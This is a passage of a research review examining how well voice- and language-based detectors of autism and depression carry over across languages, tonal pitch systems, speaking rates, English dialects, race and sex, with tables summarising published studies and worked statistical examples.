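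*Use of Automation Technologies and Data Mining in Speech Recognition for Autism*, a review, cites Fusaroli and colleagues and Lau and colleagues to conclude that rhythm and timing are more stable across languages than intonation alone. Neither group tested a detector on a language it had not been trained on. Higher average pitch was also one of the two signs that recurred in Danish and English.

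### Tests in other languages

Schmitt, Marchi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Cross-lingual Automatic Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Condition in Children's Voices*, tested more language pairs than anyone else described here, using recordings of 84 children, 37 of them autistic, in four languages. The scores below are from detectors using the eGeMAPS measurements. Each score is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 50% is chance.

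| Tested on | Autistic, non-autistic children | Trained on the same language | Trained on one other language | Trained on all three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8, 10 | 82% | 46 to 57% | 61% |
| French | 13, 16 | 83% | 40 to 58% | 52% |
| Hebrew | 7, 10 | 62% | 51 to 61% | 65% |
| Swedish | 9, 11 | 73% | 46 to 53% | 55% |

Detectors trained on one language and tested on another averaged 51.5% across the 12 pairings. Training on three languages raised the average on the fourth to 58%, which is still poor. Using a much larger set of 6,373 measurements improved results within each language, but the average across the 12 pairings was only 50.3%.

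Detectors transferred only slightly better between languages recorded with the same protocol. The English, Hebrew and Swedish children were recorded at home, where an examiner read them short stories and they spoke emotional sentences as the main character. The French children imitated intonation patterns and told the frog story. Transfer among the first three languages averaged 54%, compared with 49% for pairs that included French.

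Schmitt and colleagues blame differences in rooms and background noise, both between the four corpora and between autistic and non-autistic children. The French recordings are a version of the corpus used in the 2013 Interspeech competition, where the diagnosis could be inferred from the room, so the 83% for French may be too high.

A decade later, Kakouros and Myllylä (2026), in *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, repeated the test with Finnish, French and Slovak. They split the speech into short utterances, trained a classifier on two of the languages and tested it on the third. They describe the transfer to Finnish and Slovak as moderately successful. The last column shows the score a detector would get by labelling every utterance as autistic.

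| Tested on | Autistic, non-autistic children | Trained on the same language: accuracy, F1 | Trained on the other two: accuracy, F1 | Calling everything autistic: accuracy, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 6, 6 | 84%, 0.89 | 68%, 0.79 | 84%, 0.91 |
| Slovak | 37, 29 | 63%, 0.68 | 56%, 0.70 | 56%, 0.72 |
| French | 6, 3 | 68%, 0.56 | 28%, 0.42 | 57%, 0.73 |

The transfer scores for Finnish and Slovak look decent only because most of the utterances came from autistic children. On Slovak, the detector did no better than one that labels every utterance autistic. On French, it did far worse than guessing. Its French accuracy and F1 imply that it labelled more than 90% of the non-autistic children's utterances as autistic, but fewer than half of the autistic children's. With only three non-autistic French speakers, it is impossible to say why.

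The Finnish groups were also recorded in different settings, the autistic boys in therapy sessions at a hospital and the other boys in a discussion at a school. Kakouros and Myllylä noticed that the autistic boys talked more expressively, possibly because they knew the clinician. The Slovak corpus is the best controlled, since every child did the same map task with the same experimenter. A detector trained and tested on Slovak was right 63% of the time, seven percentage points better than always answering "autistic".

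All of these studies used hand-chosen measurements. Tests of multilingual speech encoders on autism are hard to find. The closest is the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, which included both autism and depression recordings.

### Severity scores for Hebrew-speaking children

The largest autism speech project described here has not yet tested a second language. *Reliably quantifying the severity of social symptoms in children with autism* (Eni, Ilan and colleagues, 2025) presents ASDSpeech, a system built from recordings of 197 autistic children aged one to seven at a hospital in Israel. A microphone on the wall recorded each child's ADOS session. The system uses 49 measurements, including pitch, loudness and how often the child vocalises, to estimate the clinician's ADOS score.

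The researchers trained the system on 136 children and tested it on the other 61, each of whom had two sessions one to two years apart. Its estimates correlated with the clinicians' scores at 0.54 for the first session and 0.61 for the second, explaining about 30% and 37% of the variation between children. For comparison, the clinicians' scores for the same children correlated at 0.74 between the two sessions. The system was much weaker on repetitive behaviours than on social difficulties.

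The Transmitter's *AI tool estimates social ability by analyzing speech* gives the result as "up to 60 percent accuracy", which seems to be the correlation read as a percentage. It also points out that all the children were autistic and spoke Hebrew, so the study does not show whether the system can recognise autism. Ruth Grossman, an autism researcher who worked on the American–Danish study, told the site that testing other languages was a key next step. Some of the 49 measurements, such as the number of vocalisations, do not depend on the language spoken, but they could still depend on how talkative children are expected to be with an unfamiliar adult.

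### Who is missing

Most of this research is about boys.

| Study | Languages | Autistic speakers | Girls and women among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybner and colleagues | Danish, English | 74 | 0 |
| Fusaroli and colleagues | Danish, English | 77 | 7 |
| Lau and colleagues | English, Cantonese | 57 | 13 |
| Schmitt and colleagues | English, French, Hebrew, Swedish | 37 | 7 |
| Kakouros and Myllylä | Finnish, French, Slovak | 49 | 7 |
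| Eni and colleagues | Hebrew | 197 | 47 |

Rybner and colleagues left girls out because there were too few, and because early analyses suggested that the detectors did not work well on female voices. Fusaroli's group had earlier found that vocal signs of autism were more pronounced in males. A detector trained mostly on boys could therefore miss autistic girls even in the language it was trained on. Eni and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes, but their test group had only 19 girls, so they could have detected only a large difference. The correlation was 0.63 for boys and 0.36 for girls at the first session, and about the same for both sexes at the second.

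These studies also include few children who speak little. Eni and colleagues cite estimates that 25 to 30% of autistic children remain minimally verbal throughout childhood, using fewer than 50 words. The Danish and American studies included only children with verbal ability in the typical range. Lau and colleagues analysed 33 of the 55 autistic English speakers they recruited and 33 of the 39 non-autistic ones. Their method needs 20 utterances from each person, so it cannot work for a child who hardly speaks. ASDSpeech is the exception, as about half the children in its data took the versions of the ADOS meant for those who do not yet talk in phrases.

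The speech of minimally verbal children may be qualitatively different from that of fluent speakers. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Vowel acoustic parameters in speech assessment and rehabilitation*, cite estimates that 25 to 35% of these children show signs of apraxia, a difficulty in planning the movements of speech. Some studies find that their vowels are less distinct, but the evidence is mixed. A detector trained only on fluent speakers' pitch and pauses cannot have learned these differences.

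The studies in the table all come from high-income countries. In *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Luo, Yin and Dai (2026) reviewed 65 sources and found that researchers had mostly tested vocal methods on data from the study that developed them, and that these methods risked language and dialect bias. Recordings and tools are scarce in many other places. *Multimodal AI Screening of Developmental Language Disorder in Tunisian Arabic Children*, which concerns a different condition, describes a lack of labelled recordings, standard assessments and suitable speech recognition for Tunisian Arabic. Without recordings of children whose diagnoses are known, researchers there cannot check whether a detector from abroad works.

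## Why do the signs change with the language spoken?

Markers such as slow speech and flat pitch are judged against how other speakers sound, which depends on the language. Mandarin speakers use pitch to tell words apart, Spanish speakers produce syllables much faster than Vietnamese speakers, and many of the encoders in detectors were trained only on English. Any of these could make a detector fail in a new language even if the microphones, tasks and patients stayed the same. The evidence is strongest for speaking speed. For pitch, the largest study of Chinese speakers found strong signs of depression, contrary to the usual explanation that word tones hide a depressed speaker's flat voice.

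### Pitch that tells words apart

An English speaker can say "mother" with a rising, falling or level pitch without changing the word, but in Mandarin, pitch determines which word a syllable is. Linguists describe each tone with numbers from 1, the bottom of the speaker's range, to 5, the top. The last two columns show how far the pitch moves in a speaker whose range is an octave (12 semitones), and how far it would move if depression shrank that range by a third.

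| Word | Meaning | Pitch | Range of 12 semitones | Range of 8 semitones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mā | mother | 5 to 5 | Level | Level |
| má | hemp | 3 to 5 | Up 6 | Up 4 |
| mǎ | horse | 2 to 1 to 4 | Down 3, up 9 | Down 2, up 6 |
| mà | scold | 5 to 1 | Down 12 | Down 8 |

The four words stay distinct in the smaller range because listeners judge tones relative to the speaker. *Human cortical encoding of pitch in tonal and non-tonal languages* reports that the absolute pitch of the same Mandarin tone differed across ten speakers, but its height within each speaker's own range and its movement were consistent. Still, a Mandarin speaker cannot speak at a completely flat pitch without making "scold" sound like "mother". Cantonese has six full tones, which *Focus-marking in a tonal language* illustrates with *fu*. Depending on the tone, it can mean "to call", "bitter", "rich", "to hold", "woman"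 or "rotten".

Tones could also make depression's effect on pitch look smaller. Suppose that pitch in English varies with a standard deviation of 3 semitones, all from the melody of the sentence, and that depression flattens the melody by 20%. The standard deviation falls to 2.4 semitones. Now suppose that word tones in Mandarin add independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 semitones. The overall standard deviation in healthy speakers is then √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 semitones. If depression flattens only the melody, this falls to √(2.4² + 3²), or 3.8, a drop of about 9%, even though the melody has flattened by the same 20%.

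Tones add their own variation in pitch (F0), which is roughly why *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* predicts that F0 variation will fail as a marker of depression in tonal languages. But tones may add less variation to ordinary speech than this explanation implies, and depression may flatten the tones along with the intonation.

*Fundamental frequency in English and Mandarin* (Keating and Kuo, 2012) compared English and Mandarin speakers whose voices could physically reach about the same range of pitch. The Mandarin speakers used a wider range when they said single words. When both groups read a prose passage, their ranges were similar, but the Mandarin speakers' average pitch was higher. So tones may widen the pitch range much less in connected speech than in single words. The higher average is a separate problem, because a detector that treats a low voice as a sign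 of depression would tend to classify Mandarin speakers as not depressed.

Speakers of a tone language can also sound monotonous without losing their tones. *Effect of LSVT on Lexical Tone in Speakers with Parkinson's Disease* describes 12 Cantonese speakers before and after a therapy that trains people to speak louder. Listeners asked to mark wrong tones judged about 98% of all tones correct, although transcribing the tones, a less reliable method, gave only 54%. After therapy, listeners' ratings of monotony fell from 3.1 to 2.3 on a 10-point scale, yet the standard deviation of pitch stayed at 3.26 semitones. Either this usual measure of pitch variation did not detect a real change in monotony, or the listeners were responding to the louder voices.

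### Strong pitch signs in Chinese women

*Unraveling the associations between voice pitch and major depressive disorder* (Di, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on tone and depression. The study used diagnostic interviews with 7,654 Chinese women, about half of whom had a history of recurrent depression. It compared patients with controls within each of 27 hospitals and then combined the results, so that differences between hospitals would not be mistaken for effects of depression. When the comparison was repeated on 1,084 other women, recorded six years later by new interviewers, the findings for 16 of the 20 pitch measures replicated.

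| Pitch measure | Depressed women compared with controls, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Spread in the speed of pitch change | 1.07 lower |
| Fastest pitch change | 0.97 lower |
| Time near the top of the pitch range | 0.80 lower |
| Pitch range | 0.55 higher |

These differences are large. If the first measure follows a bell curve in both groups, the depressed woman would have the lower value in about 78 of 100 random pairs with one woman from each group. Tone did not hide the pitch signs of depression. About 60% of the women spoke standard Mandarin and the rest spoke local languages or accented Mandarin, and the signs did not differ significantly between these two sets of speakers.

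The depressed women changed pitch more slowly than the controls and had a wider overall pitch range, whereas the English-language literature describes a flat voice with a narrow range. A detector that had learned from English speakers to treat a narrow range as a sign of depression would, on that measure, tend to score these patients as healthier than the controls.

Part of the wider range may come from the patients' longer recordings, which have more chances to catch an extreme value. *Genetic association analysis of human median voice pitch identifies a common locus*, which used the same women, reports an average of 193 seconds of speech per patient and 97 seconds per control. To check for effects of the interview, Di and colleagues looked only at answers to a neutral question, how much the woman weighed in indoor clothing. Fifteen of the 16 measures still pointed the same way, so the interview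 does not explain the whole pattern.

Di and colleagues also describe the patients' voices as lower, because the patients spent less time near the top of their pitch range. This interpretation is doubtful, since the depressed women's median pitch was slightly higher than the controls'. A few very high values would stretch the range and leave less time near its top without lowering the voice.

The slower pitch change could be partly due to longer syllables. A falling tone that drops 12 semitones in 0.20 seconds changes at 60 semitones per second. If the speaker stretches the syllable to 0.25 seconds, the rate drops to 48, which is 20% slower even though the pitch falls just as far. *Emotional tones of voice affect the acoustics and perception of Mandarin tones* found that sad syllables lasted longest in acted speech, by a similar margin for all four tones, while emotion did not systematically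 change pitch range. Acted sadness is a poor substitute for depression, but this pattern fits that of the Chinese patients better than simple flattening does.

Di and colleagues then trained software on the first group of women and tested it on 1,189 from the second. It reached an AUC of 0.90, although background facts such as age and education alone gave 0.70. They studied only Han Chinese women with repeated episodes, so the signs may differ in men. They also could not separate the effect of mood on pitch from the effect of word choice, which is larger in a tone language because different words have different tones.

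Studies of small corpora can easily miss such signs. In the Chinese EATD corpus, which has 30 depressed speakers, *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* found no differences between depressed and non-depressed speakers that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Reduced prosodic variation and slower articulation still ranked among the useful inputs to its classifier. Pitch signs of autism can also appear in tone languages. Lau and colleagues cite earlier studies that found them in Thai and Cantonese speakers, although their own intonation model failed in Cantonese.

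A direct test would use the same protocol with speakers of a tonal and a non-tonal language. *Examining the Speech and Voice Characteristics in Individuals with Major Depressive Disorder* describes a planned study of this kind, with German speakers in Bonn and Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong, but the recruitment target is only 20 depressed people and 20 controls. If both groups are split evenly between the cities, the 95% interval for the difference between languages in depression's effect would extend about 1.2 standard deviations either way, which is more than the largest pitch effect in the Chinese women.

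### How slow is slow?

Normal speaking speed differs between languages by more than depression is likely to change it. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts with the same content in 17 languages. They counted syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. The average was 6.63, and individual speakers ranged from about 4.3 to 9.1. Natural History gives averages of 5.25 for Vietnamese and 7.7 for Spanish.

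Languages with fewer possible syllables, such as Spanish, pack less information into each one, and their speakers make up for it by saying more syllables per second. A Vietnamese syllable carries about 8 bits of information (a measure of how hard the syllable is to predict), while a Basque one carries 4.8. Across the 17 languages studied, speakers convey around 39 bits per second.

A fixed cut-off for "slow" speech does not account for these differences. Coupé and colleagues estimate that speech rate varies among speakers of the same language with a standard deviation of 0.57 syllables per second. Suppose researchers set a cut-off to flag the slowest tenth of healthy speakers in a language with the average rate, 6.63 syllables per second. The cut-off would be 6.63 − 1.28 × 0.57, or 5.90 syllables per second. Suppose also that depression slows people's speech by half a standard deviation,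 about 0.29 syllables per second.

| Language | Average rate | Healthy speakers flagged | Depressed speakers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language with the average rate | 6.63 | 10% | 22% |
| Vietnamese | 5.25 | 87% | 95% |
| Spanish | 7.7 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A detector that used the same speaking-rate cut-off for every language would flag nearly every Vietnamese speaker and almost no Spanish speaker, whatever their mood. Some real detectors have shown a similar imbalance between languages, though nobody has shown that speaking rate was the cause. Setting the cut-off relative to other speakers of the same language would avoid the problem, but that requires recordings of healthy speakers of that language.

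Measuring speech rate in bits of information per second instead of syllables per second would also help. Speech rate in syllables per second varies more between languages than between speakers of the same language (standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.57), but in bits per second it varies slightly less (3.10 and 3.39).

The same cut-off works poorly for people speaking a second language. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* compared native and non-native readers of the same texts in English, French and Spanish. In all three languages, the non-native readers produced fewer syllables per second. They also used more syllables for the same text, because they ran fewer together. These effects multiply, so someone who produces 10% fewer syllables per second and uses 10% more syllables takes 1.1 / 0.9 times as long, or 22% longer. A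 detector that treats a long recording as a sign of depression would score that person as more ill.

Pauses are also hard to compare across languages because some silences are part of words. A *t* or a *k* contains a moment of silence while the tongue blocks the air, and Italian and Japanese have double consonants that lengthen this silence. If software counted every silence over 100 milliseconds as a pause, an Italian text with 20 double consonants, each with 130 milliseconds of silence, would gain 20 pauses that listeners would not hear as hesitation. Coupé and colleagues set their minimum pause at 150 milliseconds because the silences within words are typically shorter.

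### One protocol in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam

The strongest evidence on whether timing signs hold across languages comes from RADAR-MDD (Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse – Major Depressive Disorder), the smartphone study that supplied the recordings for Cummins and colleagues. Participants in all three countries did the same reading and free-speech tasks on the same app. All had a history of repeated depression, so the study compares people with milder and more severe symptoms and has no healthy controls. Of the 585 people who enrolled, 461 gave usable recordings.

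The researchers took 28 measurements of each recording and fitted a separate model for each measurement, task and language:

PHQ-8 score = a + u + b × measurement + adjustments

Here u is the person's own usual level, and the estimates are adjusted for age, height, gender and education. The coefficient b is the change in questionnaire score (range 0 to 24) associated with a rise of one standard deviation in the measurement. The table gives b for the reading task with its 95% interval. The paper labels the loudness figures "speaking rate", apparently by mistake, since they appear in its passage on loudness.

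| Reading task | Britain (325 people) | Netherlands (117) | Spain (143) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | −0.20 (−0.32 to −0.07) | −0.44 (−0.69 to −0.21) | −0.27 (−0.51 to −0.02) |
| Loudness | −0.28 (−0.45 to −0.10) | −0.43 (−0.73 to −0.15) | −0.34 (−0.63 to −0.08) |

In all three countries, people with worse symptoms read more slowly and more quietly. The intervals overlap so much that the true effect could be the same in all three. This supports the idea that some markers carry over between languages, partly because the researchers compared each person only with speakers of the same language. It doesn't support using a shared cut-off.

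The effects are also tiny. Even with the Dutch coefficient, a five-point difference on the questionnaire would correspond to speaking more than 11 standard deviations more slowly. Cummins and colleagues caution that their findings describe the group and may not help track changes in one person. They also accept that loudness could reflect how people held their phones, though they think this unlikely given the number of recordings.

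Slow speech was a less reliable sign when people spoke freely. It went with worse symptoms in Britain and the Netherlands but not in Spain. Quieter speech also went with worse symptoms in Britain and the Netherlands, but the Spanish data showed only a tendency. The people, phones and languages stayed the same across tasks, so the task itself affected which signs appeared.

Pauses were a weaker sign than speed and gave clear results only in Britain. In free speech, British participants with worse symptoms paused for longer. In the reading task they paused less often, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in depression. Cummins and colleagues infer that people with worse symptoms spoke slowly because they took longer to produce the sounds themselves, which would suggest slower movement more than slower thought.

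They suggest that the link between pausing and depression may hold only in English-speaking countries. But one study they cite followed 241 Japanese speakers for ten weeks and found longer pauses with more severe depression. Sample size is a simpler explanation for the differences between countries. The Dutch and Spanish intervals for speaking rate are about twice as wide as the British one. The Spanish interval extends about 0.25 either side of its estimate, so an effect of −0.20, the size of the British effect, would not have been distinguishable from zero in Spain. Several pause measures did show similar trends in the Netherlands and Spain.

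Results for the other measurements were inconsistent, perhaps partly by chance. In the reading task, each country had one link between symptoms and vocal tract resonances, but a different one each time. With 28 measurements, two tasks and three languages, the researchers estimated 168 coefficients, of which about eight would differ from zero at the 95% level by chance alone.

*Detecting the Severity of Major Depressive Disorder from Speech* (2022) reports that a neural network trained on about 60 hours of speech from the same project gave consistent results across the three languages and both tasks. This fits the idea that the languages share signs of depression, though the network may have used different cues in each one.

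### Words in the same recordings

Word choice carried over between languages less well than voice. Tokareva, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Lexical Feature Analysis of Spoken Language*, analysed 5,836 recordings from 586 RADAR-MDD participants. In English, seven word features tracked symptom severity, including measures of vocabulary variety and the use of absolutist words such as "always" and "never". In Dutch, only the number of words per sentence and the frequency of positive words did. In the recordings from Spain, no word features tracked severity.

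Differences in sample size could produce much the same pattern even if depression changed English and Spanish equally. Suppose all seven features have the same true effect in every country, and the English data had an 80% chance of detecting each one. If the other two countries' intervals were twice as wide, as in the acoustic study, each feature would have only about a 29% chance of being detected there. On average, two of the seven would be detected in each of those countries, which is the number found in the Netherlands. Finding none, as in Spain, would happen about one time in 11 if the features were independent, and more often in practice because measures of vocabulary overlap.

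Spain had more participants than the Netherlands but fewer findings, so sample size doesn't easily explain the difference. Barcelona is bilingual, and some participants may have spoken mainly Catalan in daily life. People in different cultures may also put distress into words differently, even when they answer the same question.

Tokareva and colleagues also had fewer features to choose from because software for analysing text is scarcer in languages other than English. Researchers also tend to study the English recordings more. *Identifying depression-related topics in smartphone-collected free-response speech recordings* (2023) used only the British part of RADAR-MDD, partly because Whisper's performance varied between languages. Signs will seem more common in English if researchers look for them there with better software and more data.

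None of the word features predicts symptoms well enough to build a detector yet. When Tokareva and colleagues used the features, and also text embeddings, to predict symptom scores, the predictions were close to chance in all three languages, including English. This may be partly because people were asked what they were looking forward to, which gave them little opportunity to talk about symptoms.

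### What an English encoder keeps

A speech encoder can discard a sign before it reaches the detector's classifier. Pretraining strengthens the features that help the encoder predict hidden parts of the audio. In English, the exact pitch movement within a syllable does little to identify the word, so encoding it precisely is of little use to a model trained on English. In Mandarin, that movement distinguishes words, so a model trained on Mandarin would be more likely to keep it. If the embedding lacks the movement, the classifier cannot recover it, however much labelled Mandarin speech it is trained on.

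The loss is unlikely to be complete, because English speakers use pitch for emphasis and questions. It is unclear whether a bigger model would lose more, since it has more room to store detail but may also fit the patterns of English more closely.

Pattanayak and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of WavLM pretrained on the same English speech. The smaller has 12 layers and outputs 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and outputs 1,024. The researchers took the output from about the same relative depth in each. In the table, the smaller model's score comes first. The mixed-training column comes from the ten Mandarin test speakers, and the last column comes from tests that held out each of the 52 Mandarin speakers in turn.

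| Method | English: AUC | Mandarin after mixed training: F1 | Mandarin, 52 speakers: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.785, 0.796 | 0.467, 0.299 | 0.714, 0.667 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.796, 0.823 | 0.486, 0.285 | 0.762, 0.650 |
| Recurrent network | 0.667, 0.632 | 0.333, 0.667 | Not tested |
| Contrastive network | 0.775, 0.835 | 0.488, 0.210 | 0.640, 0.691 |
| Same network, no contrastive training | 0.785, 0.866 | 0.498, 0.377 | 0.622, 0.667 |

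The larger encoder did better in English with four of the five methods. On the ten Mandarin speakers, it did worse with every method except the recurrent network, which flagged everyone as depressed. Pattanayak and colleagues call this reversal robust. They cite ML-SUPERB, a 2023 multilingual speech benchmark in which smaller encoders also carried over to other languages better than large ones.

The reversal does not appear in the results for all 52 speakers, where the smaller encoder scores higher with the two linear methods and the larger one scores higher with both networks. The differences also amount to very few speakers. With 23 depressed speakers, the support vector machine's scores imply 10 mistakes with the smaller encoder and 14 with the larger, while the contrastive network's scores imply 18 and 17.

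The claim of robustness rests mainly on confidence intervals that do not overlap, but those intervals reflect variation among clips from the same ten speakers. The researchers also ran each experiment with only one random seed. The results support the conclusion that the larger encoder's advantage in English disappears in Mandarin, but they do not establish that a larger encoder is worse.

Pattanayak and colleagues also report that the middle layers of the smaller encoder transfer best. They suggest that early layers reflect the recording site and late layers reflect the sounds of English. The evidence that middle layers transfer best is weak too, since the highest F1 in their layer-by-layer Mandarin comparison, 0.727, came from the recurrent network on the deepest layer they tried.

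Hand-chosen measurements offer a rough check, because they involve no pretraining and so cannot favour English in this way. CDMA, the network that combines 32 such measurements, scored higher on the same 52 Mandarin speakers than any WavLM result in the last column. This is consistent with an English encoder discarding something useful, but CDMA was also a more elaborate model and used each person's reading as well as their interview answers. A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same encoder design separately on English and on Mandarin, then train the same simple classifier on each encoder's output.

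## Do detectors work equally well across English dialects and accents?

Detectors don't work equally well for all speakers of English. Software that analyses words has given worse or biased results for Black Americans when assessing depression and risk of psychosis. The largest study covered here of a detector that uses only the sound of the voice found no clear gap between Black and White speakers, but a large one between men and women. These studies mostly group people by race, which is only a rough guide to how they talk. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, and a person's race doesn't show whether they have an Indian or a Nigerian accent.

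### Depression in Facebook posts

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 American adults who had filled in the PHQ-9. Half were Black and half were White, matched on age and gender. The study covers written language, but many speech detectors work from transcripts and count the same kinds of words.

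People with depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" slightly more often than other people do. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of reviews, describes this link as weak but well replicated, and cites a meta-analysis that found it equally present across ages, genders, and written and spoken language. Rai and colleagues also found the link in their whole sample, but when they analyzed each race separately, it held only for White participants. Black participants used these words more overall, whatever their level of depression. A detector that treats "I" as a sign of depression would therefore tend to give Black writers higher scores without distinguishing which of them were depressed.

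The researchers also looked at 23 groups of related words that expressed negative emotion and were associated with depression in the whole sample. Five of them, including words about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were associated with depression only in White participants. For the other 18, the association did not differ significantly between Black and White participants. This is some evidence against the idea that depression does not show in Black Americans' writing.

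Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from similar amounts of text by Black or White participants. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Model | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Word features, trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Word features, trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |
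| BERT, trained on White participants | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT, trained on Black participants | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The best model explained about 15% of the variation in White participants' scores and less than 2% in Black participants' scores. Leaving Black people out of the training data can't be the only problem, because models trained on Black participants also did poorly on other Black participants. Those models did slightly better on White participants, although with about 434 people in each group that difference could easily be chance.

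One explanation is that a few hundred people are too few to learn from. Sunny Rai, the lead author, told Penn Today that models may need more data to learn the patterns in Black individuals, or that stigma may keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media. In a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) suggests that because Facebook is public, people who face prejudice may save depressive feelings for private conversation. De Freitas adds that BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, while newer models have seen far more everyday writing, probably including more by Black authors.

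Both objections are reasonable, so the same gap may not appear in a private interview analysed by a current model. Matching on age and gender also doesn't control for income and education, which affect how people write. But the result does show that a marker can be replicated many times and still not hold for everyone who speaks the language.

### The voice without the words

Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested a commercial detector that uses only sound. They recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media and asked them to answer "How was your day?" in English for at least 25 seconds on their own devices. They trained a neural network on 10,442 people and tested it on the other 4,456, using a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as the label for depression.

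| Group | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 72% (64 to 80) | 76% (69 to 82) | 74% |
| White | 71% (68 to 74) | 73% (70 to 75) | 72% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 80% (73 to 87) | 69% (60 to 76) | 74% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67% (61 to 74) | 78% (73 to 82) | 72% |
| Women | 74% (71 to 77) | 69% (66 to 71) | 71% |
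| Men | 59% (54 to 64) | 84% (81 to 87) | 72% |

The detector did about as well on Black speakers as on White speakers. Because the sample of Black speakers was small, its true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from about seven percentage points lower than for White speakers to ten points higher. This range rules out a gap as large as the one in the Facebook study, if the two studies can be compared at all.

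The figures leave out 920 people for whom the detector was too unsure to give an answer. This probably didn't hide a racial gap, because the *Supplemental material* shows that 9.9% of them were Black, against 9.4% of everyone tested. Two other choices could matter more. The researchers dropped 6,574 people for unusable audio, which may have excluded people with cheap phones or noisy homes more often than others. They also seem to have tuned the detector on the same 4,456 people they tested it on, which would make every result in the table look better than it should. Three of the five authors work for the company that makes the tool and have equity in it.

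The gap between men and women is much larger than any gap between races. The detector missed 41% of depressed men and 26% of depressed women. Yet the average of sensitivity and specificity is almost the same for both, so the detector separates depressed from non-depressed people about as well among men as among women. It misses a larger share of depressed men because the shared cut-off is too high for them.

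Mazur and colleagues suggest that software may learn to associate a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression, because fewer men than women are depressed. Their own detector could easily do this, since its inputs include numbers designed to tell speakers apart. In the same way, if people with a certain accent were rarely depressed in the training data, the detector could learn to classify anyone who sounded like them as not depressed. A voice-only tool does avoid errors in transcripts, but their result for men shows that sound can carry bias too, even though they argue that such a tool avoids "the inherent biases of natural language processing devices".

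### Small groups and weak models

Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, studied anxiety and depression, but compared racial groups only for anxiety. For that comparison, they used 229 recordings of 30 native English speakers giving speeches, and a model that estimated each speaker's self-reported anxiety from pitch, loudness and two measures of how irregularly the vocal folds vibrate. They tested the model on each speaker after training it on the others.

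| Group | Speakers | Average reported anxiety | Average estimated anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American women | 3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| African American men | 3 | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| Hispanic women | 2 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| Hispanic men | 7 | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| White women | 9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| White men | 6 | 51.8 | 51.9 |

The model's relative error was 0.090 for African American speakers and 0.065 for White speakers. The table is better explained by a weak model than by one that processes Black speakers' voices less accurately. The model's anxiety estimates were between 50 and 52 for every group, so it had learned little beyond the overall average. African American speakers reported the least anxiety, so their estimates were the furthest above their true scores. A weak detector tends to make its largest errors on the group furthest from its training average, even if accent has no effect on it.

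African American speakers had lower pitch than White speakers of the same sex, and their voices were less regular on at least one of the two measures. But the statistical tests counted recordings rather than people, and the 21 recordings of African American women came from only three speakers. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which African American women had a lower average pitch than White women but men's pitch did not differ, and another study that found no difference at all. If the differences are real, they could affect detection, since low pitch can count as a sign of depression.

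Yang and colleagues excluded non-native speakers from the anxiety analysis because accent affects acoustic measurements. This makes the comparison between races cleaner but removes the people whose accents would test the model hardest. The model is likely to make errors on non-native speakers because people tend to speak more slowly in a second language. Bilingual speakers may also differ in pitch. Another study they cite found that people who spoke only English had a higher typical pitch than English-Spanish bilinguals.

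Yang and colleagues and *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (Estevez, Ortega and Miguel, 2026) both compare how well detectors work for men and women on the standard American depression interviews. Yang and colleagues' first detector flagged one of 44 women and one of 63 men, when 17 of the women and 14 of the men were depressed. The average of its sensitivity and specificity was close to 50% for both sexes, so by that measure it treated them almost equally, but only because it was useless for both. Equal scores for two accents would mean just as little without checking how high they are.

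### Telephone calls in poorer neighbourhoods

Karlin and colleagues tested a detector on 2,007 recorded calls between case managers and members of an American health plan. The detector combines the sound of the voice with a transcript made by commercial speech recognition. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, but they used zip codes to place members on a four-level index of social vulnerability based on factors such as poverty, crowded housing and lack of a car.

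They measured accuracy with the concordance correlation, which is 1 when the estimates match the questionnaire scores exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The last column gives the typical error on the 24-point questionnaire.

| Neighbourhood | First set of calls: agreement | Held-out calls: agreement | Held-out calls: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least vulnerable | 0.61 | 0.61 | 3.8 points |
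| Second level | 0.57 | 0.54 | 4.0 points |
| Third level | 0.57 | 0.47 | 4.2 points |
| Most vulnerable | 0.46 | 0.44 | 4.6 points |

Agreement is lower for people from more vulnerable areas. Only 51 people in the held-out calls came from the most vulnerable areas, so true agreement for them could be between about 0.2 and 0.6. The areas rank in the same order in both sets of calls, so the pattern is less likely to be due to chance. Dialect is one possible cause, along with poor phone lines, background noise and other illnesses.

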